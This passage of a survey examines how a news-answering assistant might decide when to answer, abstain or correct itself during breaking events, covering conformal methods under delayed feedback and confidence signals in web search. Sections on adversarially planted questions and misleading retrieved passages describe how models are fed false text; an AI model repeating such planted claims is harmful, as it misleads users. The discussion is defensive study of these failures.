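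Breaking news also has no fixed end, whereas most of these systems know how long the record will be and must answer by its last measurement. Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues (2022) removed the fixed end in *When to Classify Events in Open Times Series?* and tried their approach on predicting machine failures, but they assumed that the warning signs stay the same over time. Renault and colleagues leave penalties that change between training and use to future work. Developers of news assistants would face both problems at once.

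The closest test to breaking news uses social media posts. In *LLM-based Few-Shot Early Rumor Detection with Imitation Agent*, Zeng, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained a small agent to read posts about a claim in order and decide when to stop. A language model then classified the claim as a rumour or not. The researchers trained the agent on examples because they considered it too hard to put a value on earliness and accuracy. In some examples, reading stopped as soon as the language model gave the correct label. In others, it stopped only once the label would stay correct through the last post. The agent also learned to avoid the pattern of cases the language model got wrong even after reading every post.

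On four datasets of real rumours, the system was more accurate and quicker than earlier methods, and the approach worked with several language models, including Llama 3 and ChatGPT. These results don't show that learned waiting produces good abstentions, because the system must classify every claim by the time the last post arrives and the agent has no separate penalty for silence. The system also never has to serve users with different reasons for asking.

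### Correcting an answer already given

An assistant that can reach its users again could answer early and correct itself later. Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues (2021), in *Early and Revocable Time Series Classification*, studied systems that may change their decisions but incur a penalty for doing so. Their system changes a decision when the current prediction differs from the last one, no later time looks better for the change, and the change lowers the expected total penalty.

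Changing a decision occasionally helps a system that lacks perfect foresight, though a system that had it would always do better by deciding once, at the right time. On 34 datasets, only 3% of first decisions were worth changing when the penalty for delay was low, and 8% when it was higher. Even so, systems that could change their decisions did significantly better across a wide range of penalties. The advantage disappeared when the penalty for a change was more than about a tenth of the penalty for an error. A system that took the penalty for changes into account did better than one that ignored it.

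A wrong answer about news can do harm before it is corrected. If the assistant tells the woman "no" at two o'clock and corrects itself at four, she may already have walked past the market. This framework includes penalties only for the final error, the delay and each change, so the developer has to add that harm to the penalty for the first answer.

The threshold for answering depends partly on how much harm a correction can undo. Suppose a wrong death toll carries a penalty of 10, a later correction undoes 80% of the harm, and sending the correction adds a penalty of 1. The total penalty is then 3. If silence carries a penalty of 2, the threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.33, provided that the correction always arrives. Now suppose naming the wrong suspect carries a penalty of 50, and a correction undoes only 10% of the harm because the name has already spread, as it did after the Kirk killing.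 The penalty then falls only to 46, and the threshold stays at about 0.96.

An assistant also needs a rule for withdrawing an answer without replacing it, which the systems of Achenchabe and colleagues cannot do. Leaving an answer in place carries an expected penalty of 10(1 − *p*) if people can still act on it. Withdrawing it carries a penalty of 2 for the silence and, say, 1 for the message. Withdrawal is therefore better when *p* is below 0.70, although the assistant needed a confidence of 0.80 to give the answer. The gap between these thresholds keeps the assistant from sending a new message every time its confidence slips from 0.81 to 0.79. The researchers tested their systems on sensor records and similar series, so their results don't show how readers respond when an assistant changes or withdraws an answer.

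### Choosing when to predict

All the methods so far rely on estimates from past events. Another line of theory is about what a forecaster can achieve just by choosing when to speak, with no knowledge of how events arise. Drucker (2011), in *High-Confidence Predictions under Adversarial Uncertainty*, introduces it with a frog that wants to cross a road once. The frog sees which minutes had cars but cannot see a car coming. If at most one car will ever pass, any fixed plan fails if the car arrives at the minute the frog crosses. A frog that picks one of the first 20 minutes at random has at most a 5% chance of being hit.

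Drucker proves a much stronger result. Suppose the share of minutes with cars keeps returning to about 10% or less in the long run, whatever the pattern of traffic. A frog that becomes bolder when it sees fewer cars can then cross safely with a probability as close to 90% as it likes, though it may have to wait a very long time.

Drucker also considers a forecaster who makes one prediction about an average, such as the share of the next *N* hours that will have an aftershock. The forecaster chooses both when to predict and *N*. Qiao and Valiant (2019), in *A Theory of Selective Prediction*, describe a simple method in which the forecaster picks a timescale at random, then a random stretch of that length. The forecaster watches the first half and predicts that the second half will have the same average. The method works because no sequence can be erratic at every timescale. If single hours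 are as random as coin tosses, for instance, the averages over long stretches will be steady.

For a sequence of 2<sup>*k*</sup> observations, the expected squared error is at most 1/*k*. For 1,024 hourly observations, about six weeks, that limit is 0.1, which allows a typical error of about 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a million hourly observations, it is still 0.05. Qiao and Valiant prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

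The forecaster must also be free to choose both the time and the window. If either is fixed in advance, some sequence keeps the expected squared error at 1/64 or more, however long the sequence runs. A person who asks "Will there be an aftershock tonight?" fixes both, so the guarantee would suit an assistant that publishes bulletins at times it chooses better than one that answers questions.

Liu and Qiao's *Online Prediction with Limited Selectivity* (2025) examines cases in between, where the forecaster may make predictions only at certain times. To measure the forecaster's freedom, they divide the total length of each run of consecutive gaps between those times by the longest gap in the run, then take the largest result. A hundred equal gaps give 100, and the worst-case error shrinks as this number grows. But if the forecaster may predict only at hours 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, each gap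 is twice the last and the measure never reaches 2, so the worst-case error never approaches zero, however long the sequence. Public interest in an event may thin out similarly, with many questions on the first day and few in the second week.

These results are theorems about sequences of numbers, not tests of assistants. They hold only if the forecast doesn't affect the sequence. Aftershocks meet that condition, but a crowd that reads "no second gunman" may go back into the street, and a wrongly named suspect may go into hiding. The results also don't apply directly to a question with one settled answer, such as whether there was a second gunman, because there is no average to predict.

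## Correcting the threshold when answers are checked late

A developer who cannot predict how overconfident an assistant will be after an attack can still adjust its threshold as results come in, raising it after wrong answers and lowering it after right ones. Much of the theory behind this comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn a model's scores into sets of candidate answers and aim for a chosen share of those sets, such as 90%, to contain the correct answer. The standard theory assumes that somebody checks each answer before the next question arrives. During a breaking event, the check may come most of a day later, and the first answers to be checked are not typical of the rest.

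### From prediction sets to abstentions

To build a prediction set, a developer takes past questions with known answers and gives each true answer a score equal to 1 minus the probability the model assigned to it. Suppose 90% of these scores are 0.85 or lower. The set for a new question then contains every candidate answer with a score of 0.85 or lower, meaning a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives "no second gunman" a probability of 0.80 and "second gunman" a probability of 0.20, the set contains both. About 90% of such sets contain the true answer if the new questions resemble the past questions, but questions during a breaking event often don't.

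Gibbs and Candès proposed a correction in 2021, which they called adaptive conformal inference. Let α be the target miss rate, where a miss is a set that leaves out the truth, and let err<sub>*t*</sub> be 1 if the set in round *t* misses and 0 if it doesn't. The method builds each set with a level α<sub>*t*</sub> that changes after every round:

α<sub>*t*+1</sub> = α<sub>*t*</sub> + γ(α − err<sub>*t*</sub>).

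The step size γ controls how fast the level moves. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the level from 0.100 to 0.091, so the next cut-off includes 90.9% of past scores instead of 90%. A hit raises the level to 0.101. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the level holds steady only when one set in ten misses.

If the level falls below 0, the set contains every candidate and cannot miss. If it rises above 1, the set is empty and always misses. The level therefore can't drift far outside the range from 0 to 1, and Gibbs and Candès used this to bound the miss rate without assuming anything about the data. With the numbers above, the miss rate after *T* rounds is within 91/*T* of the target, which is 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and 0.9 after 10,000.

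If an assistant answers only when the set contains exactly one candidate, its answers can be wrong more often than the sets miss. Suppose 10 of 100 sets miss the correct answer, 50 contain every candidate, and the other 50 contain just one. The sets with every candidate cannot miss, so all ten misses can fall among the 50 single answers, which gives a selective risk of 20%. If there were only 20 single answers, half of them could be wrong. The guarantee limits selective risk only to the target miss rate divided by the share of questions answered.

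The same limit applies if the developer skips the sets and updates the abstention threshold directly, for example by adding 0.009 after a wrong answer and subtracting 0.001 after a right answer or an abstention. A threshold above 1 stops all answers, so wrong answers cannot stay above 10% of all questions in the long run, though they can be a much larger share of the questions the assistant answers.

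Such rules need separate evidence that they lead to good decisions. Wang, Zhou and Dobriban (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization*, point out that the long-run miss rate doesn't determine the chance of a miss in any single round. In one of their tests, a classifier forecast price spikes in South Australia's electricity market, and a decision rule chose whether to cut consumption. When the loss from a missed spike was 19 times the loss from a needless cut, a worst-case rule based on ordinary adaptive sets cut consumption every time, although 98% of the half-hours had no spike. An assistant with the same fault would decline every question. The researchers' method, which accounts for losses when choosing the sets, reduced the average loss by 54% compared with acting directly on the classifier's probabilities. None of their tests involved an assistant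 that could decline a question, so any benefit for news is still a conjecture.

### What a 14-hour delay does

In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, El Halabi and Brandt (2026) examined what happens when every result arrives τ rounds late. Their update skips ahead by the same number of rounds:

α<sub>*t*+τ</sub> = α<sub>*t*</sub> + γ(α − err<sub>*t*</sub>).

With a delay of five rounds, the result of round 1 changes the level for round 6, whose result changes the level for round 11, and so on. Rounds 2, 7 and 12 belong to a separate sequence, which the first never affects. The method is therefore equivalent to running five ordinary copies of adaptive conformal inference in rotation, each with a fifth of the data.

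False rumours on Twitter took a median of more than 14 hours to resolve. If an assistant receives one question about the market attack every five minutes, a 14-hour delay means it has no feedback for the first 168 rounds. After that it runs 168 separate sequences, each of which updates its level once every 14 hours. A miss at noon enlarges the set at 2 a.m. the next day and affects the one at 4 p.m., but none of the sets in between. With γ = 0.01, a level that starts at 0.10 falls below 0 only after 12 misses in a row, so even if every set missed, a week would pass before the assistant began to return sets with every candidate.

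El Halabi and Brandt's bound on the miss rate grows in proportion to the delay. In the example, the bound guarantees a miss rate within one percentage point of the target after 9,100 rounds, or about a month, if there is no delay. With a delay of 168 rounds, the same guarantee takes 1.5 million rounds, or 14.5 years. A step size of 0.1 would cut that to about 19 months. These are worst cases, and a real system would usually get close to its target much sooner, but the guarantee takes too long to be useful during a news event.

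Late results may still help if conditions change slowly. El Halabi and Brandt use the delay-to-memory ratio, *r* = τ/*L*, where τ is the delay and *L* is the number of rounds it takes for the correlation between past and present errors to fall to about 37%. In the simplest case, the correlation that remains when a result arrives is *e*<sup>−*r*</sup>. With a 14-hour delay, if the cause of the assistant's overconfidence has a memory of one day (288 rounds), *r* is 0.58 and 56% of the correlation remains. If the memory is two hours, *r* is 7 and less than 0.1% remains.

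They tested the ratio *r* on artificial forecast errors, mostly in runs of 7,000 rounds, with delays of up to 40. When the errors were independent of one another, the delay made no difference, and larger steps only made the predictions less efficient. When part of each error carried over to the next, *r* explained the results much better than the delay alone, reducing the scatter between them by 79%. Large steps worked best when *r* was well below 1, but once *r* passed 1, the smallest available step was often best. The reduction in scatter was smaller when only the typical size of the errors persisted (46%), and smaller still when the errors switched at random between two regimes (9–27%).

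An attack is more like an abrupt change, which has no memory length. In simulations of such changes, longer delays made the drop in performance deeper but not consistently longer. After the largest shift in the average error, recovery took 131 rounds with a delay of 5 and 114 with a delay of 40. But the researchers chose the best step size for each delay after seeing the simulation's results, while a developer has to choose it before the attack. They also found that large shifts needed larger steps.

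### One threshold for every result

A developer can instead keep a single threshold and apply each result when it arrives. For this rule, *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (Wang and Simeone, 2026) gives a bound that adds the longest delay to the other terms rather than multiplying them by it. With a step of 0.01, scores between 0 and 1 and a longest delay of 168 rounds, the guarantee of one percentage point takes about three months instead of 14.5 years.

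The drawback is that the threshold can overshoot. Suppose it starts at 0.75 when 0.90 would be strict enough, and a quarter of the assistant's answers are wrong. The first 168 results then contain 42 wrong answers and 126 right ones, which raise the threshold by 42 × 0.009 − 126 × 0.001, or 0.252. The threshold reaches 0.90 after about 100 of these results. The remaining 68 or so are also for answers given at 0.75, so the threshold climbs to 1.00 and the assistant stops answering. Returning to 0.90 takes another 100 rounds, more than eight hours, even if no more wrong answers are found.

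Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by limiting the step to 0.5 divided by the delay in rounds, a limit they describe as a tuning heuristic. For a delay of 168 rounds, the limit is about 0.003. The same results would then raise the threshold only to about 0.83. It would not overshoot, but it would still be too low more than a day after the attack.

Somebody also has to follow each open claim until it settles, and a small team can follow only a few at a time. Wang and Simeone's method chooses at random which predictions to follow and for how long, and gives more weight to results that had a lower chance of being seen. They tested it on 3,610 trivia-style questions with simulated delays. When it could follow eight questions at once, it stayed close to its target at every average delay tested, from 10 to 50 rounds. A simpler policy of following only the eight newest questions failed when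 the average delay reached 40 rounds, because it dropped nearly every question before the result arrived. After an attack, a team that can follow eight claims should therefore pick some at random and stay with them, even when newer rumours appear.

Some claims are never verified. In *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data*, Tu and Giesecke (2026) prove that the miss rate on unchecked predictions cannot be recovered from the observed data. Two systems can have identical records on checked predictions even if one is always right on the unchecked ones and the other is often wrong. Their long-run guarantee requires results to go missing completely at random. Nearly a third of the rumours on Twitter stayed unverified, and there is no reason to think they were a random sample.

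Tu and Giesecke partly make up for missing results by using similar cases whose results are already known, as a forecaster of Tokyo share prices can use the American trading session that has just closed. A news assistant could use earlier attacks in the same way. But Tu and Giesecke also prove that the data cannot show whether the other cases are similar enough, so the developer has to assume that they are.

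Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, go further and assume that nobody ever checks a prediction the system issues. In each round, the system either issues a prediction set or asks for the true answer. It asks at random, in about 10% of rounds when there are 1,000 and 1% when there are a million, and uses the answers to choose how large its other sets should be. The researchers count every request as a miss, so their guarantee also limits the miss rate among the sets the system issues. For an assistant, this would mean sending a random sample of questions to a human fact-checker. Early in a shooting, however, the fact-checker may not know whether there is a second gunman either.

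These guarantees all apply to averages over many rounds. A 10% miss rate over 10,000 rounds allows 1,000 misses, all of which could fall in the first four days. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (Liu, 2026) examines a stricter rule, under which misses may never exceed 10% of the rounds so far. The first nine sets must then contain every candidate, so an assistant would have to decline the first nine questions. Liu assumes that each result arrives before the next prediction. With a delay of 168 rounds, the assistant would have to count every unchecked answer as a possible miss, so it could answer only 16 of the first 168 questions.

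### Why the first results mislead

Because true rumours tend to settle sooner than false ones, true claims are overrepresented in the first results. If 1,000 rumours begin at the same time and 700 are true, then with the same delay curves as before, 350 true rumours and only 28 false ones settle within two hours. About 93% of the settled rumours are true, compared with 70% of all 1,000.

| Hours since the rumours began | Share settled | Share of settled rumours that are true |
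|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 92.5% |
| 5 | 64% | 89.8% |
| 10 | 80% | 85.3% |
| 24 | 91% | 77.0% |
| 48 | 97% | 72.0% |

Suppose an assistant repeats all these rumours as fact. Its real error rate is 30%, three times the target, so its threshold should rise. But after two hours, only 7.5% of its checked answers are wrong. The 28 errors raise the threshold by 0.252 and the 350 right answers lower it by 0.350, so the threshold falls by about 0.10 and the assistant becomes more willing to answer.

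The bias reverses when the assistant denies a rumour. The second-gunman report had a 20% chance of being true, but confirmation within two hours was slightly more likely than refutation (10% against 8%). Across many such reports, about 57% of the early results would be confirmations, so an assistant that always answered "no" would seem to be wrong that often when its real error rate was 20%. Early results therefore make repeating rumours look safer than it is and denying them look riskier, and a developer who updates one threshold from both kinds of answer may not notice either error.

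If every result arrives eventually, the bias fades. Wang and Simeone's bound for updating the threshold as results arrive holds for any pattern of delays up to a known maximum, even if the delays depend on whether the claim is true. But the bound is useful only once the number of rounds far exceeds the maximum delay, and by then most people will have stopped asking about the attack.

One remedy is to ignore all results until the claims reach a certain age. If the developer waits 48 hours, 72% of the settled rumours are true, close to the actual rate of 70%. The threshold then stays unchanged for two days, which at least keeps it from moving in the wrong direction.

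With survival weighting, the developer can use results sooner. Each result gets a weight of 1 divided by the chance that a rumour with that outcome would have settled by now. After two hours, half of the true rumours have settled, so each settled one counts twice. Only 9.4% of the false rumours have settled, so each of those counts 10.6 times. The 350 true and 28 false results then represent about 700 true and 300 false rumours, which are the correct proportions.

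The weights have to differ between true and false claims. Wang and Simeone's weights for random delays depend only on how long a result took, because the two assume that the delay is unrelated to the outcome. Weighting every result at two hours by the inverse of the overall chance of settling, 38%, would multiply the counts of true and false rumours by the same 2.6 and leave the share of true rumours at 92.5%.

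Outcome-specific weights are unstable when there are few results. Out of 100 rumours, about three false ones settle within two hours. The weighted estimate of the share of true rumours is 77% if two do and 62% if four do. The estimate also depends on delays measured in earlier events. If false rumours now take a median of 28 hours instead of 14, the old weights give an estimate of 82%. A single error that counts 10.6 times also raises the threshold by almost 0.10, so the developer would need a smaller step to avoid overshooting.

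Alternatively, the developer can keep the settled results and count each open claim as its current probability of being true. By the earlier calculation, a rumour still open after two hours has a 56% chance of being true. The 622 open rumours then add about 350 true ones to the 350 already confirmed, which again makes 700. This estimate varies less than the weighted one, but it assumes that 70% of the rumours were true initially. If that assumption is wrong, the early results correct it only slowly.

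Neither remedy works for claims that never settle. A false rumour with no chance of settling would need an infinite weight, and filling in its probability only repeats what the developer already believed. If 30% of rumours never settle, the developer can estimate the error rate for the other 70% but has to guess it for the 30%.

### Inputs planted by an adversary

Some people may try to mislead an assistant on purpose. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) models this as a stream of ordinary questions into which an adversary can insert any number of others. Every wrong answer counts as a mistake, but an abstention counts against the system only if the question was an ordinary one. The system never learns which questions the adversary inserted. Declining every question would be safe against the adversary but would leave all the ordinary users without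 answers.

*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works when the distribution of ordinary questions is known. The method keeps every candidate rule consistent with the answers checked so far. For each new yes-or-no question, it measures how much uncertainty would remain after "yes" and after "no". If both amounts are large, it declines to answer. Otherwise, it gives the answer that would leave more uncertainty. A mistake then removes at least a quarter of the total uncertainty, which limits the number of mistakes. For the simplest kind of rule, such as a single cut-off on a line, the method makes at most 32 mistakes over 10,000 questions and abstains on an average of no more than two ordinary questions, however many questions the adversary plants.

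Without that knowledge, the system has to trade mistakes against abstentions on ordinary questions. Over 10,000 questions, the best methods for the simplest rules can limit these to about 100 of each, or to 10 mistakes and 1,000 abstentions, ignoring constants. Yu and Blanchard's earlier method had about 1,000 of each in the balanced case. They also proved that no method can escape the trade-off, because for any system that answers a million questions, some adversary can cause an average of at least 31 mistakes or at least 500 abstentions on ordinary questions. Blanchard and colleagues show that the achievable trade-off stays essentially the same when the system sees the true answer only after it has answered. Their tightest results assume that the adversary chooses its questions in advance. If the adversary reacts to the system's replies, they have comparable guarantees only for certain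 kinds of rule.

A breaking event violates several of this model's assumptions. The model assumes that ordinary questions come from a stable source, but questions about an attack change from hour to hour. It also assumes that the true answers follow one fixed rule and that the system sees them promptly. Most importantly, it assumes that the adversary can plant questions but cannot falsify the results. After an attack, a hoaxer is more likely to plant a fake police statement, which may mislead both the assistant and the people who check its answers. If false confirmations make half of the wrong answers look right, an update rule with a target of 10% errors will settle at a real error rate of 20% and a recorded rate of 10%.

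## Confidence signals in an assistant that searches the web

The rules so far assume the assistant already has a confidence score. An assistant that searches the web has to build that score from things it can measure before anyone knows the truth: the model's stated confidence, how well its repeated answers agree, whether the retrieved text has enough information to answer the question, whether sources conflict, how old the documents are, and how many are independent.

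Suppose a news agency repeats the local station's report at half past two that police are hunting a second gunman, and ten news sites print the story within minutes. The woman near the market asks her question again, the search returns those ten articles, and the assistant's candidate answer changes to "yes". All ten articles rely on one unnamed official, so the score for "yes" should be hardly higher than it would be after one article, but most of the available signals would push it much higher.

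### Stated confidence and repeated answers

A developer can ask the model how sure it is. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model a question and its own earlier answer, then has it pick one of ten labels, from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). The developer can also measure agreement by running the same question several times, with some randomness, and counting the matching answers. Comparing longer answers requires a natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates whether one text supports or contradicts another. *Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion* (2026) scores each sentence against each repeated answer as *c*/(*c* + *e*), where *c* is the probability of contradiction and *e* the probability of support. A high average score means the model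 contradicts itself.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with agreement between repeated samples on 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 96% of the time for one model and 94% for the other. Agreement with three further samples did so only 77% and 79% of the time, partly because the models repeated some of their mistakes. For six of the two models' 17 wrong answers, all three further samples agreed with the wrong answer.

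Confidence scores that rank answers well can still be inaccurate. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 60–78 percentage points above accuracy. A developer can correct for a steady gap by raising the threshold, but the gap may vary. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers in equivalent words, 4–9% of decisions at a threshold of 0.8 flipped. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that models stated higher confidence in the same partial reasoning when the prompt contained additional context. Putting ten articles in the prompt might therefore raise the score even if the other nine add nothing to what the first one reported.

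Agreement across repeated answers can be a weak confidence signal, because an assistant that answers ten times from the same ten articles will probably say "yes" ten times. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), agents that share a collection of documents can provide much less independent information than their number suggests, and repeated sampling has the same problem. Running a new search for each sample would help only if the searches found different reporting.

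### Whether the retrieved text suffices

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed checking the retrieved documents instead of the model's confidence. It defines a set of documents as sufficient if a plausible answer to the question follows from it, and insufficient if the information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. A second model reads the question and the documents and labels the documents sufficient or insufficient. Given one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases.

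A developer can run the check on live questions because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. But by design, documents can count as sufficient even if the answer they support is false. The ten reprinted articles are sufficient for "yes" whether or not the official was right. The woman's four reports at two o'clock were arguably insufficient because they conflicted. If the reprints push the police statement out of the search results, the label could change to "sufficient" without any new information about the event.

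Models also abstained less often when given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 100% and 18.6%. But abstaining whenever the documents are insufficient would be too cautious, because the leading models of the time still answered 35–62% of such questions correctly, partly from memory and partly by guessing among a few options.

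Joren and colleagues therefore combined the label for sufficient documents with the model's own estimate of being right. For open models, they sampled 20 answers and asked the model five times whether an answer was correct. A logistic regression, fitted to questions with known answers, combined the two signals into one score for the threshold. Among the questions the model answered, the share it got right rose by 2–10%, although on one dataset the regression gave the label no weight. A regression fitted to past questions may have the wrong weights for news. Insufficient documents about a settled event usually mean that the search was poor, and the model may be able to answer from memory, but in the first hours of an attack they may mean that nobody knows the answer yet.

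### When sufficient text is wrong

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested whether small models can tell missing evidence from misleading evidence. Three open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters answered the same questions with different sets of five passages. In the "missing" set, no passage contained the answer. For the "misleading" set, Setiawan replaced the right answer in one passage with a plausible wrong one, for example changing the singer of a song from Tami Lynn to Anne Archer. The other four passages contained no answer, so nothing contradicted the false one.

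When told to abstain if the context was insufficient, the models answered at most 1% of questions with missing evidence. They answered 41.6% of questions with misleading evidence, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name. The table compares this instruction with four other policies.

| Policy | Answered with misleading text | Answered with good text |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% |
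| Abstain if the context is insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Compare with an answer from memory | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Check the passages against the answer from memory | 14.0% | 54.7% |

Like the sufficiency label, the instruction fails because the model checks for enough text and finds it. Longer reasoning about sufficiency hardly helps.

The last two policies do better because they bring in outside information. In both, the model answers a second time without any documents. One policy abstains if the two answers differ, and the other abstains if an NLI model finds a passage that contradicts the answer from memory. Both skip the check when the model has little confidence in its memory. However, the comparison policy also declined about half of the questions that the models could answer correctly from good text, and the NLI policy declined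 31%.

Neither policy suits a breaking event, because the model learned nothing about the event in training. Without documents, one model in the study declined 95% of the questions in one dataset, so the comparison lowered its answer rate on misleading text only from 13.6% to 13.0%. Another possibility is that a model has learned that nearly all attackers act alone. After an attack, the comparison would then block true reports of a second gunman as well as false ones. Setiawan did not test frontier models, which may be harder to mislead.

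### Conflicting pages and the trouble with the newest

Search results about a breaking event usually contain several versions of the same fact. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examines how models handle this. Its test suite, TREK, has 144 questions from three existing datasets, all about facts that change quickly. The table gives the accuracy of some of the 13 models tested.

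| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 16.7% | 40.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.8% | 16.0% |

Search helped every model in this comparison, but its quality mattered. When Hu and colleagues replaced GPT-5.4's built-in search with DuckDuckGo, the model's accuracy fell to 36.1%, lower than with no search.

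The researchers then traced the errors of the two best models. An automated judge checked whether the search results for each error contained the information needed to answer. If they didn't, the judge decided whether the search queries or the search engine was at fault. Separately, the researchers gave the model only the correct pages. If it still failed, they recorded an error of interpretation. If it succeeded, they added the other pages and counted any failure as distraction. People who reviewed 94 errors agreed closely with the automated labels.

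Of GPT-5.4's failures, 88.9% involved a mistake after retrieval and 27.8% a mistake in searching (some involved both). For Gemini 3.1 Pro the figures were 100% and 23.1%. The main cause was distraction, where a model that could answer from the correct pages alone failed when it also saw conflicting pages. In the test of commercial chatbots on BBC stories, by contrast, most errors came from failed searches. The difference is probably due in large part to the questions, since each BBC question could be answered from a single article, while many TREK questions require a model to combine several pages and discard outdated ones.

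To find out which pages do the damage, Hu and colleagues fixed the documents and varied the misleading ones, keeping their number about the same:

| Pages provided | GPT-5.4 mini | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct pages only | 70.8% | 70.1% |
| With outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% |
| With outdated and off-target pages | 55.6% | 61.8% |
| With false pages as well, web addresses visible | 43.1% | 43.1% |
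| The same pages, web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% |

Outdated pages did the least harm. In two earlier benchmarks, nearly all the misleading pages were older than the correct one, so a model could succeed by always choosing the newest. Hu and colleagues made this strategy unreliable in two ways. They added newer pages that answer a slightly different question, such as which artist has won the most Album of the Year awards when the question isn't limited to artists. They also put new dates on old pages, as some websites do to attract clicks.

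After an attack, the newest page can contain outdated information. If the police say at 2:40 that they have ruled out a second gunman, a site might still reprint an earlier agency story at 2:50. The assistant needs to know when somebody last checked a claim, but a page's date only shows when the page was published. The assistant could instead trace each claim to its earliest report and use that time. Predictions of how long a fact will stay true would then help it decide which claims are too old to rely on.

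Models rely on a page's date and web domain. When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of correct and outdated pages but left the text alone, accuracy fell by 7.3 percentage points. Swapping the domains of correct and false pages lowered it by 23.6 points. Against false pages, telling GPT-5.4 mini to judge every page before answering raised its accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6% with web addresses visible and from 34.0% to 43.1% with them hidden. Both results were still well below its score on correct pages alone. The facts in TREK typically change over days or weeks, so results could be worse for a story that changes by the hour.

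A developer who wants a separate conflict signal can use an NLI model to compare the candidate answer with each article. The Z-number method splits a source into chunks of up to 300 words and keeps the one with the largest margin of support over contradiction. Neutral text adds no evidence either way. The police statement from 1:20 mentions only one suspect, so it would count as neutral on the second gunman, and the assistant would find no conflict with the ten articles. Death tolls can cause the opposite error, because "294 dead" and "289 dead" look contradictory even though the Colombian disaster agency published both, one after the other. The assistant has to attach a time to each claim before it compares them.

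### Evidence retrieved but not used

An assistant may find the right page without opening it. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that had changed after the models they tested were trained. In 53.6% of the cases where GPT-5.6 Luna used its own web search, it opened no page and relied on the extracts in the list of results. Asked in August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, it searched once, opened none of the 18 results and said yes, citing an old article on PayPal's site, although Enrique Lores had held the job since March.

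The researchers then gave Luna and six open-model set-ups identical search results. Answers that relied on extracts alone were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. Harder questions might account for some of that gap, but a direct test suggests that reading the page matters. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, endorsed 14 of 50 outdated claims about sports when it had to find the page itself, and none when the page was in its prompt. Having the page in the prompt only halved the errors of the much smaller Qwen3 8B, from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49. The page still had some influence on Qwen3 8B when it failed. The current answer ranked above the outdated one in some later layers, then fell below it just before the output.

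These results give developers a signal that is easy to collect, because the assistant's log shows which pages it opened. They could require the assistant to open at least one page before it asserts anything. During a breaking event, the extract may also come from an earlier version of a page that the newspaper has since rewritten. Opening the page would fix that, but it wouldn't help with the ten reprints, because the whole story is the same in each.

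### Ten articles, one source

Ten articles that copy one report should count as one report. Suppose the assistant first gives a second gunman a 10% chance, and a report of a second gunman is three times as likely to appear if he exists as if he doesn't. One report triples the odds from 1:9 to 1:3, a probability of 25%, and ten copies of it leave the probability there. Ten independent reports would multiply the original odds by 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, and raise the probability to 99.98%.

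Many real cases lie between these extremes, because an outlet may reprint the agency's story and add a call to the police. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for sources whose errors follow a normal distribution with equal variance and correlation ρ. Together, *k* such sources are worth

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Using that number as the power of 3 gives:

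| Correlation between the articles' errors | Ten articles are worth | Chance of a second gunman |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 99.98% |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 27% |
| 1 | 1 | 25% |

The formula is only approximate for yes-or-no reports. In Shao and colleagues' exact calculation, three agreeing reports with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 1.7 independent ones, while the formula gives 1.9. Under the earlier penalties, the assistant should say "yes" only if its confidence is above 60%, which it would be with a correlation of 0.2 but not 0.5. *Arabic Financial NLP* (2026) points out that ten copies count as ten if the question is how widely an explanation has circulated. The assistant could correctly tell the woman that the story has spread widely.

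Copying is common among news outlets. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, compared 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 by splitting each into overlapping five-word sequences and measuring how many the articles shared. They found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of the articles, and the real share is probably higher because their sample left out many of the originals. In a labelled sample of matches, agency stories were the most common kind, followed by articles shared between papers with the same owner.

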